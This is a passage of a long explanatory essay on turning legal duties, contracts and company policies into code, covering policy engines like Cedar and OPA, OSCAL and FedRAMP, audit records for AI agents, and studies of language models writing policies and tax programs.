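| What follows from a failure | The service refuses the deletion | An engineer restores the entries from backup or tells the lawyer |
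| Evidence | A record of each request and decision, and a monthly attempt to delete a test entry | Dated results showing both counts |

The company needs both the preventive control and the nightly count, because the preventive control can't stop a disk from failing or an administrator from closing the whole storage account. The nightly count would reveal either event, but only if the ranking software supplies the number of entries written. If the storage service supplied both numbers, a lost entry would be missing from both and they would still match.

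An auditor should ask for this evidence as well as the company's written retention policy. Sharma and Kunkel (2026) point out in *Ontological Knowledge Blocks* that a written statement that "logging is in place" can't show whether individual decisions have correct timestamps.

### Where the decision happens

Systems that enforce rules usually separate four jobs, which the access-control standard XACML calls policy administration, information, decision and enforcement. When an engineer at the company tries to delete a log entry, they work together as follows:

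1. The records team has already written the deletion policy and published the approved version (administration).
2. The storage service receives the engineer's request, holds it, and asks a policy engine whether to proceed. A policy engine is software that evaluates encoded rules against facts about a request and returns a decision.
3. Other systems supply the facts, such as the engineer's role, the entry's age and whether the entry is under a legal hold, an instruction to preserve records for a court case (information).
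4. The policy engine computes the answer (decision).
5. The storage service deletes the entry or refuses (enforcement).

If the lawyer later extends the period to a year, the records team changes one policy and nobody has to rewrite the storage service. *A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025) proposes the same separation for organisations that share data and AI models. A researcher would collect evidence, such as signatures from a dataset's owners, and present it to a policy engine. The engine would issue an approval, and a "guardian" around the dataset would accept only that approval.

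A weakness of this separation is that the engine can't enforce anything itself. An administrator who deletes files directly from the disk doesn't trigger a request, so the engine never checks the deletion. The engine also can't detect incorrect facts. If the storage service reports an entry's age as 200 days when it is 20, even a correctly written policy will allow the deletion.

### Open Policy Agent and Cedar

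Open Policy Agent (OPA) is a free, general-purpose policy engine. A program sends it structured data, OPA evaluates that data against policies written in a language called Rego, and the program acts on the result. The result can be a yes or no, or something longer, such as a list of reasons. If no rule covers a request, the result is undefined unless the policy's author has set a default.

Cedar, a policy language that Amazon developed, is narrower. It answers whether someone may perform a particular action on a particular thing. The company's deletion policy could look like this in Cedar:

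```
permit (
  principal in Role::"RecordsOfficer",
  action == Action::"DeleteLogEntry",
  resource
) when { resource.ageInDays >= 184 };

forbid (
  principal,
  action == Action::"DeleteLogEntry",
  resource
) when { resource.legalHold };
```

The "principal" is whoever makes the request, and the "resource" is the log entry. The `permit` policy lets records officers delete entries that are at least 184 days old, and the `forbid` policy stops everyone from deleting entries under a legal hold. Suppose Ana, a records officer, makes two requests.

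| | 90-day-old entry, no hold | 200-day-old entry, on hold |
|---|---|---|
| Does the `permit` policy apply? | No | Yes |
| Does the `forbid` policy apply? | No | Yes |
| Decision | Deny | Deny |

Cedar denies Ana's request to delete the 90-day-old entry, even though no policy prohibits it, because it denies any request that no `permit` policy covers. Both policies apply to the 200-day-old entry, and Cedar denies that request because a prohibition always overrides a permission, regardless of the order of the policies. Ana can delete that entry once the hold ends.

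This makes it safe to add a prohibition without rereading every existing permission. It is less convenient for legal texts, which often contain exceptions to prohibitions. If a court could authorise the deletion of an entry on hold, a new `permit` policy for that case would have no effect, so the author would have to write the exception into the `forbid` policy. Catala, by contrast, lets an encoder attach an exception to any rule.

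### When a fact is missing

Suppose nobody has recorded whether a 200-day-old entry is on hold. Cedar can't evaluate the condition in the `forbid` policy, so it reports an error and skips that policy. The `permit` policy still applies, and Cedar allows Ana to delete an entry that a court may need. Cedar's validator can warn about this in advance if the company has declared the field as optional. The records team can then replace the last line of the `forbid` policy:

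```
unless { resource has legalHold && !resource.legalHold };
```

This version forbids deletion unless the record shows that there is no hold. Rego has a similar problem, because `not input.legal_hold` is true when the field is missing. This is negation as failure, which also made the British Nationality Act program refuse citizenship to abandoned babies.

Denial is a safe response to a missing fact here because the entry stays where it is. Denying a heating grant because a week of income is missing would be a poor response, so that case goes to a caseworker as "unknown". Any check needs this third result alongside pass and fail, and the person who receives the case should also be told why the result is unknown. The nightly count should also return "unknown" if the storage service doesn't respond, since there is then no information about the logs.

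Existing tools can count an unknown result as a pass. On GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code, a project can require certain checks to succeed before anyone merges a change. Kainan and Hershman warn that GitHub also accepts a required check if its result is "skipped" or "neutral". A check that can't find the evidence it needs must therefore report a failure so that GitHub blocks the change.

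If every doubtful case goes to a person, reviewers may receive too many low-risk cases. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) warns that teams may then bypass the control or approve everything mechanically. The company should count its unknown results and fix their most common causes, such as a hold field that staff often leave blank.

### OSCAL, from catalogue to result

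A large computer system can have hundreds of controls, and its auditors need to know which requirement each one serves and when someone last tested it. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL), from the US standards institute NIST, is a set of file formats for recording this, but it doesn't enforce the controls. Iorga's *The Anatomy of OSCAL Models* shows that OSCAL files form a chain in which one imports another. NIST's catalogue of security controls includes AU-11, on keeping audit records, which the company could use for its logs.

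| OSCAL file | What it could contain for AU-11 |
|---|---|
| Catalogue | The general control: keep audit records for a period that the organisation sets |
| Profile | The selection of AU-11 for this kind of system, with the period set at 184 days |
| System security plan | How the company does it: the deletion policy and the nightly count |
| Assessment plan | The tests an assessor intends to run, such as trying to delete a 90-day-old entry |
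| Assessment results | What the assessor did and found |
| Plan of action and milestones | Problems still to fix, with deadlines |

According to NIST, an assessor can trace a finding back through these files to the original control, and a change in any of them can trigger a new assessment. But the chain starts at the control catalogue, so someone still has to record that the company relies on AU-11 to meet a duty in the AI Act, and that 184 days is the lawyer's reading of "six months".

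### How far US government use has got

The main test of OSCAL in government is FedRAMP, the US programme that certifies cloud services for federal agencies. In January 2026 FedRAMP reported that it had processed more than 100 authorisations in 2025 under Rev5, its traditional route, and that none of the submissions used OSCAL. No formal participant in the first pilot of 20x, a newer route built around automated evidence, used it either. The OSCAL Foundation's *Machine-Readable FedRAMP Artifacts* (2026), a presentation by a group that promotes the format, lists some likely reasons. People who gave feedback thought OSCAL technically viable but too complex, very difficult to adopt and short of tools, and they complained that its flexibility creates ambiguity.

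FedRAMP proposed requiring Rev5 providers to submit their security documentation in OSCAL or another approved machine-readable format from 30 September 2026. Providers that still hadn't complied a year later would have lost their certification. Most of the public comments expressed deep concern about the complexity. In March, FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026) limited the full requirement to Class D, the highest security class. Other Rev5 services would supply some machine-readable data and put most of the rest in semi-structured text. Existing services would have until their first annual assessment from November 2027. FedRAMP also declined to build the missing tools, saying this would require at least three to five times its budget, and left the job to industry.

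The final rules came out on 24 June. If a rule includes a FedRAMP schema, which specifies the fields a file must contain, providers must supply a JSON file that matches it (FedRAMP, 2026). FedRAMP's *Propelling Change* (2026) makes the rules mandatory from 1 January 2027 and ends new Rev5 applications after 11 June 2027. OSCAL still has a role, since a May preview by FedRAMP (2026) required agencies' own compliance tools to read and write both OSCAL and JSON. On 2 November, FedRAMP (2026) announced the first full 20x certification in Class C, the class for moderate-risk services.

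The US government is therefore committed to machine-readable compliance data, but there is little sign yet that cloud providers will use OSCAL to supply it. Matching a schema shows only that a file has the right fields in the right form. The June rules sensibly keep providers responsible for the accuracy of what they submit, even when someone else prepares it.

### Recording what AI agents do

AI agents, programs in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, have prompted new designs for recording decisions as they happen. *AGL-1* (Sure, 2026), a conceptual model with no test results, lists the minimum record for an agent that retrieves a document: the query, who or what made it, the access decision and the reason for it, and which version of which source the agent used.

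Mohsenzadegan and colleagues built and tested a program called VeriWeave Govern, which sits between an agent and the tools it wants to use. For each proposed action, it applies these steps in order:

1. It denies the action if any matching rule prohibits it.
2. It sends the action to a person if a matching rule requires review, if required evidence is missing or unreliable, or if no rule matches.
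3. It allows anything else.

It records the evidence, the matching rules, the reasons for the decision and a hash of the policy, a short code that changes if anyone edits the policy. An auditor can use the record to rerun an old decision under the policy that governed it. The program also links the records:

```
hash of record n = SHA-256(hash of record n-1, followed by record n)
```

If someone alters an old record, its hash no longer matches, and neither does any later one. Someone who controls the whole store could recalculate every hash, so the operator has to keep a copy of the latest hash elsewhere or sign the records.

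VeriWeave made the expected decision in 98.9 per cent of 60,000 artificial cases and never allowed an action it should have stopped. But the expected answers followed the same logic as the program, so this mostly shows that the software works as designed. The researchers learned more by removing one safeguard at a time. Without the evidence check, VeriWeave wrongly allowed 29 per cent of all cases. It wrongly allowed 21 per cent when prohibitions no longer took priority, and 13 per cent when unmatched actions no longer went to a person.

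The researchers also wrote 150 scenarios based on EU and Austrian law and had two people label them independently. The two agreed on every one, which suggests that the scenarios were fairly easy. VeriWeave, OPA and Cedar each matched 80 per cent of the labels. In every mismatch, the engine sent an action for review that both people would have allowed. Gemma 4 31B, a language model, matched 97 per cent. The engines' policies were more cautious than the two people, so the difference doesn't show a limit of policy engines. None of the four wrongly allowed an action, but only 70 scenarios called for review or denial, so the true rate of such errors could still be around 4 per cent.

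Kainan and Hershman, who work for the software company JFrog, propose a record that links each code change made by an agent to the logs of the agent sessions that produced it. A separate checkpoint would block any change whose record was missing or altered. They describe the components but don't report using them in practice. They acknowledge that a valid signature proves who produced a record and that nobody has changed it since, but doesn't prove that the record is complete or true.

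### Passing every check and breaching the duty

A control tests a proxy, something easier to measure than the duty itself. Sharma and Kunkel's prototype checks whether an AI system shares computing time fairly between two research groups. It divides the difference between the groups' hours by the larger allocation and compares the result with a limit. If a group of three people and a group of thirty each get 100 hours, the difference is zero and the allocation passes. Sharma and Kunkel call the measure a simplified proxy and tested the prototype in only 24 runs on handcrafted cases.

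The company's log controls have the same kind of gap. Suppose it encrypts its log entries, changes the encryption key every 90 days and destroys the old key, as its security team recommends. Every entry stays in storage for 184 days. The storage service blocks early deletions, the nightly counts match, and an assessor records a pass for AU-11. In the fifth month a rejected applicant complains, and a regulator asks for the logs of her case. The company can only hand over files that nobody can read. It has breached its duty despite passing every check, because keeping a log must mean keeping it readable.

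The company could add a nightly test that decrypts an entry from 180 days ago. That would catch a destroyed key, but not a software update that stopped recording how the system ranked each applicant. More tests like this would catch only the failures that someone has already thought of.

The problem dates back to at least 1990, when, according to FedRAMP, NIST reviewed federal agencies' computer security plans and couldn't tell whether they were real planning tools or "only artifacts produced to satisfy an external submission requirement". To find gaps nobody has anticipated, the company needs an exercise that starts from the duty instead of the controls. For example, its lawyer could pick an applicant the system ranked five months ago, ask the engineers for the complete log of that decision, and try to work out from it what happened.

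## Contracts and organisational policies

A company can usually change its own policies, and it can change a contract if the other side agrees, but it can't change a legal duty such as the AI Act's requirement to keep logs. An encoder who finds a gap in a private rule can therefore ask the people who wrote the rule to fill the gap that week, without waiting for a court or a parliament. The parties to a contract can also agree that the code prevails over the prose. Courts will generally respect such an agreement, but it leaves more questions open than it appears to.

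### When the code prevails

Suppose an insurer sells a farmer drought cover. A program pays her 50,000 euros if June's rainfall is below 20 millimetres, using readings from one weather station. The contract is written in both prose and code, and under its terms the code prevails if they differ. On 3 June the station's sensor jams and starts sending zeros. About 60 millimetres of rain falls that month, but the program adds up the readings, gets 4 millimetres and pays her.

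The farmer can argue that the prose makes payment depend on rainfall while the code makes it depend on readings, and that the code prevails. The insurer can reply that both versions contain the same condition and that the program applied it to a false fact. A court would have to interpret the agreement, including the priority clause, which is itself in prose. The Law Commission of England and Wales suggested in 2021 that courts interpret coded terms by asking what they would mean to a reasonable person who understands code. If the contract made the station's figure final even when wrong, the insurer took the risk of a jammed sensor and the farmer will normally keep the money.

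If it didn't, the insurer can try to recover a mistaken payment. In *Kelly v Solari* (1841), an English court held that insurers could recover money they had paid because they had forgotten that a policy had lapsed. A claim that the contract itself was based on a mistake would be weaker, because the sensor jammed after the parties had signed.

That kind of claim matters more when programs make the contracts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a fault cut a cryptocurrency exchange's own trading program off from outside market prices. A trading firm's program then sold ether for bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange reversed the trades the next day, although its terms made filled orders irreversible. Singapore's highest court ruled against the exchange by four to one. The majority looked at what the firm's programmer had known and found that he hadn't set out to exploit other people's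 mistakes. Lord Mance dissented, reasoning that any reasonable trader who saw those prices would have realised something had gone badly wrong.

A German court could also rely on good faith, which section 242 of the Civil Code requires of both parties. A farmer who knew it had rained all month might struggle to justify keeping a drought payment. If she had covered the sensor herself, section 162 would treat the condition for payment as unmet. English law has no general duty of good faith, though courts imply one in some contracts.

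The parties also can't exclude mandatory law. If the insurer sold rain cover to holidaymakers, EU consumer law would require written terms to be in plain, intelligible language, and most holidaymakers can't read code. A court could also find the priority clause unfair, in which case the clause would not bind the customer.

A court that rules for the insurer can order repayment even if nobody can reverse the program's transfer. Without a court, people may have to change the record of the transfer. Under the terms of The DAO, an investment fund on the Ethereum blockchain, the fund's code took priority over any explanation of it. In June 2016 someone used a flaw in the code to withdraw ether worth about 50 million dollars. Most of the network's operators agreed to alter the ledger and return the money, but a minority kept the original ledger because they thought the code should be binding.

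### Monitoring a contract without executing it

Parties can represent a contract formally without letting a program move money. Symboleo, a language that researchers at the University of Ottawa and elsewhere introduced in 2020, describes a contract as obligations and powers that change state as events occur. A sale of meat might include these terms, here in paraphrase:

```
pay:      the buyer must pay by 30 June
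interest: if pay is violated, the buyer must also pay interest
suspend:  if pay is violated, the seller may suspend deliveries
```

When the buyer pays on time, the first obligation is fulfilled. If 30 June passes without payment, the obligation is violated, the duty to pay interest starts, and the seller gains a power that she can choose not to use. Analysts can also search such a specification for sequences of events the parties didn't intend, such as a suspension that never ends.

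Suppose the bank's data feed omits a payment. A monitoring program wrongly reports a violation, and the seller phones the buyer, who sends a receipt. A self-executing version that suspends deliveries would leave the buyer without meat until they resolved the error. The two versions differ mainly in what the parties connect the program to, since the researchers have also built a tool that turns Symboleo specifications into smart contracts, which are programs that run on a shared ledger.

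### How derivatives firms agree on a reading

Private firms also interpret public rules together. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required firms to report derivative trades to central databases. In the EU, both sides of a trade generally have to report it, and since April 2024 the reporting standard has contained 203 fields.

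In an invented example, two banks agree a trade by phone at 16:58 and confirm it in writing at 17:04. The rule requires them to report the time of execution. One bank reports 16:58 and the other 17:04, so the database contains two conflicting records of the same trade.

The International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's main trade body, runs a project called Digital Regulatory Reporting to prevent such differences:

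1. Specialists from the firms go through the reporting fields and agree how to read each one.
2. Developers write the agreed reading as code and attach a reference to the provision behind it. The code takes its facts from the Common Domain Model, a shared format for describing trades and later changes to them.
3. ISDA publishes the code. A firm can use it to produce reports or to check the output of its own system.
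4. When a regulator changes the rule or issues guidance, the group revises the shared code, and each firm installs the new version.

The first release covered revised US rules that took effect on 5 December 2022. ISDA has since added rules from other places, including the EU, Britain, Japan, Australia and Singapore.

The agreed reading doesn't bind a regulator. EU law makes firms responsible for reporting correctly, so a bank that reports the wrong time can't transfer that responsibility to ISDA. If the regulator publishes guidance that contradicts this reading, firms should follow the guidance, and a court can reject both. Following the agreed reading doesn't make a wrong report correct, but it may help a bank show that it took care, since the bank can produce the provision, the group's reasoning and the code. That could reduce a penalty.

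Agreeing on one reading also makes errors harder to notice. When the banks report 16:58 and 17:04, the regulator can see from the mismatch that someone may be wrong. If the group chooses the phone call but the regulator meant the written confirmation, the two reports will match but be wrong, as will those of every other firm that uses the code. The people choosing the reading also work for firms that have to pay for collecting the data, so they have an interest in the cheaper option.

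These risks seem worth accepting because the regulator can read the published code and correct one shared mistake more easily than dozens of private ones. A regulator could also promise not to penalise firms that use an approved version, much as Australia protects taxpayers who rely on public rulings. In 2018, British regulators began testing a more ambitious idea under the same name, in which regulators themselves would issue machine-executable reporting requirements.

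### Why company policies resist encoding

Unlike a statute, which has an official text, professional drafters and courts that can settle its meaning, a company policy may be spread across a handbook, web pages and old emails, and nobody may know who owns it. In principle the owner can resolve any doubt quickly, but the encoder first has to find someone willing to take on that role.

Exceptions can be hard to find even within one document. In *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, An, Bayless and colleagues encoded Ryanair's refund policy with Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks, a service that uses language models to turn a policy into logical rules, then tests a chatbot's answers against them. Near its start, the policy denies refunds to anyone who didn't travel on a flight that operated. A later section lists exceptions, including passengers whom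 the airline refused to board. The service encoded both passages as unconditional rules. When someone asked about a passenger denied boarding on a flight that operated, it classified the situation as impossible, because one rule granted a refund and the other denied it.

The policy also offers a possible refund for a delay of at least five hours, but it is unclear whether a passenger who waited and then flew can claim it. A programmer can add the missing exception by consulting the policy's text, but only the airline can decide whether the passenger who flew qualifies for a refund.

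Even a precise policy can leave a choice open. Nair, Lipka and Daly (2026), in *Policy-as-Logic for Robust Reasoning over Rules*, encoded an airline's baggage fees and found more than one permitted answer to 94 of 300 queries. The rules didn't settle which of several bags travelled free, so the total depended on which bag the program chose. The researchers told the program to choose the cheapest result, which is sensible but determines how much the airline charges.

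The benefit of encoding also depends on the kind of rule. Nair and colleagues had language models extract the facts and a solver apply the baggage rules. This method was 94 to 100 per cent accurate with three models and 61 per cent accurate with a small one. When the same models were given the policy as text, they reached at most 38 per cent. For workplace conduct rules, such as a ban on working under the influence of alcohol, encoding brought no consistent gain, and both methods scored between 93 and 97 per cent. The model still had to judge the conduct, which left almost nothing for the solver to compute.

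### One sentence from a travel policy

In another invented example, a company's travel policy says, "Staff should fly economy unless the flight is long or their manager has approved an upgrade." Finance wrote the policy and the travel desk applies it, but human resources owns a staff handbook page that allows business class on flights over five hours. The encoder asks who can decide between the policy and the handbook. After some discussion, the chief financial officer accepts ownership, has the handbook page removed and answers the remaining questions.

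| Words | Question | Owner's answer |
|---|---|---|
| "should" | Is this a rule or advice? | A rule |
| "the flight is long" | How long, and does a connection count? | One flight of more than six scheduled hours |
| "their manager" | Which manager? | The department head, who can't approve her own trip |
| "has approved" | When and how? | In the booking tool, before booking |

The travel desk then mentions that it always books business class for a colleague with a serious back condition. Nobody had written this down. In many countries an employer must make reasonable adjustments for disabled staff, so the company can't simply abolish the exception. The owner leaves it out of the code and has the booking tool send every request that fails the test to the travel desk. The encoder writes the rest in Rego, the language of Open Policy Agent:

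```
package travel

default allow := false

allow if input.cabin == "economy"

allow if {
    input.cabin == "business"
    input.longest_flight_minutes > 360
}

allow if {
    input.cabin == "business"
    input.approver == input.department_head
    input.approver != input.traveller
}
```

A flight of exactly six hours fails the test, as the owner intended. But suppose the head of sales has left and the booking tool records both the vacant post and a missing approval as `null`. The two values are equal and neither is the traveller, so everyone in sales can book business class without approval. The encoder has to require that the approver isn't `null`, and the tester needs a case with a vacant post.

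### Rules that models generate

Several research teams have built systems that use language models to produce such rules. Almost all the published results come from these teams, so it matters what they compared their systems' output with.

*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy, 2026) describes a tool developed at Apple. A model first decides whether a sentence states an access policy, and splits any sentence that contains several. It then extracts the decision, subject, action, resource, condition and purpose, which the software can check against the organisation's lists of valid terms. Finally, the model writes Rego, which standard tools check for errors and compile. Of 485 access-control statements, the tool accepted 389 and produced 371 policies that compiled.

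The tool also generates tests. Of the compiled policies, 82.2 per cent passed the tests for requests they should allow. That is 305 policies, or 63 per cent of the original statements. For requests they should deny, 98.9 per cent passed, but this means little because a policy that denied everything would also pass. Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy mainly blame the test generator for the failures. But the tests come from the same extracted parts as the policies, so if the model extracts "their manager" as any manager, the policy and its tests will contain the same error. The researchers acknowledge the risk of correlated errors and plan to separate the tests from the policies.

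*Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis* (2025), an academic study with no policy generator to promote, gives some idea of how often models get the logic wrong. In the study, models explained existing access policies and then rebuilt them from their explanations. The best reasoning model produced an equivalent policy 93.7 per cent of the time, compared with 45.8 per cent for the best non-reasoning model.

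*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) has a reviewer settle the meaning before a model writes the final policy in Cedar. The reviewer, who can be a person or another model, approves each small requirement separately. If the text doesn't show whether a list of permitted cases is complete, the system asks. It uses the approved requirements to calculate which requests the policy must allow and which it must deny, and a solver checks every draft against both.

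Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 cases with separately compiled reference policies. In 178 cases, its policy allowed exactly the right requests, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. Three runs didn't finish. The other 19 policies passed all of AutoCedar's checks but were wrong because the approved requirements were wrong, and at least 16 of them granted access that the reference denied. This is the strongest evidence here, but the same team designed both the system and the cases, and the cases are worded more clearly than real policies. The team hasn't yet tested the system with human reviewers.

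*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a system that generates Cedar policies from an AI agent's instructions, tool descriptions and policy documents. One model writes a draft, Cedar's tools check it for syntax errors and contradictions, and a second model judges whether it matches the documents. The researchers, who work for the security company Sondera, applied the system to 88 invented rules for agents that handle medical records. Other researchers had already encoded 23 of these rules by hand.

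Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded agent runs, and the policies blocked between 94 and 100 per cent of those that tried to change a record. They attribute the high rate to broader coverage of the rules. However, the rate includes ordinary tasks, and they didn't measure whether an agent could still do its job. They also state that the policies can't block a run that never attempts a change, but in one set of 300 ordinary runs the policies blocked 167, of which only 85 had attempted a change. A hospital would need to know how many of those blocks were correct.

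### Policies for what a chatbot may say

Other policies govern a chatbot's answers. IBM's Granite.Trust format, described in *Granite. Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026), stores each risk in a structured file that lists what a reply can't contain and what it may. In a sample policy on underage drinking, a reply can't include ways around an age check but may give the legal drinking age. The entries are free text, so a language model has to judge whether a reply complies. The format organises a policy well but doesn't make it machine-evaluable in the way the six-hour limit is.

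In one trial of the format, five specialists, including lawyers and engineers, discussed 102 draft policies, and a sixth person with real authority in the organisation decided which to approve. They ended with 80, after merging duplicates and dropping some risks that the approver didn't think needed a policy. In a separate trial, three legal experts wrote a new policy and copied the file into Word to edit it. Both groups largely ignored the fields for the version and the response to a violation. The trials had nine participants in total, so they show only that such a process can work. The format has no field for the source document or the approver, so a company would have to keep its approval record elsewhere.

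Amazon sells Automated Reasoning checks as a finished product, and its marketing can be compared with the research. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, promises "up to 99% accuracy" in its announcement *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails adds automated reasoning checks in Sydney* (2026). An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, tested the service on 563 question-and-answer pairs, three times each. In the strictest setting, three model translations of an answer had to agree before a solver could approve it.

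| Measure | Meaning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Soundness | Share of all decisions that weren't wrongful approvals | 99.4% |
| Recall | Share of correct answers that the service approved | 14.9% |
| Accuracy | Share of all decisions that were right | 42.4% |

A checker that rejected every answer would score 100 per cent for soundness. An and colleagues defend the trade-off by arguing that wrongly approving an answer does more harm than sending a correct one for review, which is reasonable for a bank. But a buyer who expects 99 per cent accuracy may not expect the service to withhold approval from 85 per cent of correct answers.

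Nobody had corrected the encoded policies in that test. After several hours of human work on the Ryanair policy, soundness on 62 test items rose from 96.8 to 100 per cent and recall from 25 to 45.5 per cent. The people making the corrections had access to about two-thirds of those items, so the gain may be smaller on new questions. AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026) acknowledges that results depend on how well the customer has defined the policy.

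The service also checks only what the policy has variables for. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims that he can hand in homework late because he has a fake doctor's note. If the policy has a variable for a doctor's note but none for whether it is genuine, the service may classify the claim as valid. The service reports its findings but does not block answers, so the company that runs the chatbot still has to decide which ones reach a customer.

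## How well language models translate legal text into code

Language models can do several jobs in turning a legal text into a working program, and research papers often report them under a single accuracy figure. A model can answer a legal question itself, draft a program that answers it, repair the program once someone supplies correct answers, or judge whether the program matches the text. For the heating grant, the requests would look like this:

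| Task | Request to the model | What the score counts |
|---|---|---|
| Answering | "Does this applicant qualify?" | Right answers about individual cases |
| Drafting | "Write a program for this policy." | Right results when someone runs the program |
| Repairing | "Your program refuses her, but the council should pay. Fix it." | Right results on cases the model hasn't seen |
| Judging | "Does this program match the policy?" | Agreement with a lawyer who has read both |

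Mistakes have different effects when a language model assesses applicants itself than when it writes a program to assess them. If the model gets five of 100 applicants wrong, the five may have nothing in common. If the program gets five of the same 100 wrong, one faulty line is probably responsible. A programmer can find and fix that line, but until then everyone in the same position will get a wrong answer.

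In *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (March 2025), Georgetown University researchers tested some of these tasks separately on the rules for food stamps and Medicaid, using models of that time such as GPT-4o. Chatbots gave mixed answers to eligibility questions, often in a confident tone. The models wrote better code when the prompt was detailed and the policy was simple. The researchers concluded that people must review the output. Models have become much better at coding since then, so these results are useful mainly as a baseline.

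### A tax program, one line at a time

The best recent evidence on drafting and repair comes from Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026), in *Law and Order*. They had seven language models turn US federal and state tax forms, 26 in all, into programs. A tax form consists of numbered lines and boxes, which they call cells, and each calculated cell has an instruction such as "add lines 1 and 2". Their method works as follows:

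1. Software extracts the cells from the form and creates an empty function for each one. The researchers checked this step by hand.
2. A model reads the form and its official instructions and fills in the functions in Lean, a programming language that can also check mathematical proofs.
3. The program runs on sample returns from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax package, which supply the correct value of every cell.
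4. If a cell's value is wrong, the model rewrites the function for that cell. The cycle repeats up to 20 times.
5. The researchers freeze the program and run it on different returns, which accountants wrote for a benchmark called TaxCalcBench.

Comparing cells makes mistakes easier to find. If a program overstates someone's tax by $1,000, the first cell with an incorrect value usually shows which of a hundred lines is wrong, while the total doesn't.

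For comparison, the researchers also had models calculate returns directly, and had them repair programs by ordinary self-debugging, in which a model sees the program's results and can revise any part of the code. The table gives the percentage of returns for the 2025 tax year with no incorrect cells. A dash means the study reports no result.

| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer with web search | First draft of program | After self-debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
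|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 38 | 66 | 95 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 40 | 64 | 52.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 40 | 48 | 55 | 92.5 | 72.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 6 | – | 62.5 | 95 | 85 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | – | – | 27.5 | 75 | 75 |
| GPT-5.5 | – | – | 17.5 | 37.5 | 95 |

The smallest model, Qwen 3.6 8B, got no returns right with any kind of program.

Han and colleagues emphasise that GPT-6's accuracy rose from 66 per cent without a program to 100 per cent with a repaired one. Most of that gain came from writing the program, since the first draft already got 95 per cent of returns right. Claude Opus 5.5 needed repair much more, and its first draft did worse than its direct answers with web search.

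A program can score badly because of a single wrong line. For the 2024 tax year, GPT-5.5's repaired program calculated 91.4 per cent of cells correctly but only 35.3 per cent of returns. This was mainly because the model got the refund line wrong, so every return with a refund failed.

Cell-by-cell repair isn't clearly better than self-debugging. On the 2025 returns, self-debugging did better for Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3, and cell-by-cell repair did better only for GPT-5.5 among the models in the table. In the 2024 results, cell-by-cell repair did better for two of the three models. Self-debugging lowered GPT-6's score from 100 to 86.3 per cent and Claude Opus 5.5's from 92.2 to 76.5 per cent, while cell-by-cell repair left both unchanged. The third model, GPT-5.5, did better with self-debugging. Repair can evidently break working code, so a team that uses it should hold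 back some cases with known answers and run them after every round.

### How much a perfect score shows

*Law and Order* reports 100 per cent accuracy on 51 returns. The 2024 percentages fit that total, but the 2025 percentages for direct answers give whole numbers of returns only if there were 50, and those for programs only if there were 40. GPT-6 therefore seems to have got 33 of 50 returns right with web search, and its repaired program 40 of 40.

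The missing returns could have been harder than the rest. If the 40 returns were among the 50 and the programs would have failed on the other ten, GPT-6's repaired program would still have 40 of 50 right, well above 33. Claude Opus 5.5's program would have 34 of 50 right after cell-by-cell repair, against 32 for direct answers with web search. The program's advantage therefore holds for GPT-6 even in this case, but could almost disappear for Claude Opus 5.5 with this repair method.

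The researchers also state that the models never saw the test returns during drafting or repair. However, their repair prompt names TaxCalcBench and includes the detail that the reference program rounds to whole dollars for those returns. This may have helped the repaired programs match the expected format, though it doesn't reveal any answers about tax.

A larger limitation is that the test returns don't run all of the code. They ran 73.1 per cent of the branches, the alternative paths that the code can take, so a program could get every test return right and still have mistakes in the rest. The repair returns for 2024, at most two per form, ran 94.6 per cent of the cells but only 44 per cent of the branches.

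One of GPT-6's programs, which the paper prints in full, seems to contain such a mistake. For 2025, US workers can deduct tips from their taxable income, but the deduction shrinks by 100 dollars for each 1,000 dollars of income above 150,000, or above 300,000 for couples who file jointly. A separate deduction for car-loan interest shrinks for each 1,000 dollars "or portion thereof", so a partial 1,000 dollars counts as a whole one. The statute doesn't use those words for tips, and the official form has taxpayers round down. The program rounds up for both deductions. An unmarried waiter with 10,000 dollars in tips and an income of 150,500 would lose 100 dollars of his deduction. If this is the version that Han and colleagues tested, none of the test returns exposed the mistake.

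For a more thorough check, the researchers sampled 50 cells that Claude Opus 5.5 had written and used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to compare each with a reference version. Claude Code proved that 43 were equivalent and found inputs for which the other seven gave different results. In six of those seven, the mistake was in Claude Opus 5.5's version. For example, its program for Virginia looked for the label "SpouseDOB", but the label in the data ended with a colon. The program therefore never counted a spouse as 65 or over, so some couples missed an exemption.

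In the remaining cell, the reference version incorrectly gave widowed taxpayers a figure of $400,000 instead of the $200,000 specified in the instructions. If a return used in the repair loop had included a widowed taxpayer and contained the same mistake, the loop would have made the model replace correct code with incorrect code.

### What the tax authority had already settled

Han and colleagues had the models translate the US tax authority's forms and instructions into code, because these documents require much less legal interpretation than statutes and regulations. The authority writes them for ordinary taxpayers, consolidates each year's changes and breaks the calculation into small steps. It had already settled the requirements, so the models didn't have to interpret the tax code.

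This result is valuable because writing the code takes a lot of work. OpenTaxSolver's tax programs for 2025 run to about 16,000 lines. But if the instructions misstate the statute, the program will too. After *Loper Bright*, a US court wouldn't defer to the authority's reading merely because the statute is ambiguous. The test returns wouldn't reveal the error if the accountants who wrote them followed the same instructions.

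The repair stage also needs correct values for intermediate steps, which few organisations have. The council would have to do most of the work of encoding the heating grant before it could use the method, because it would have to define "weekly income" and work out a set of cases by hand, including each applicant's four-week average.

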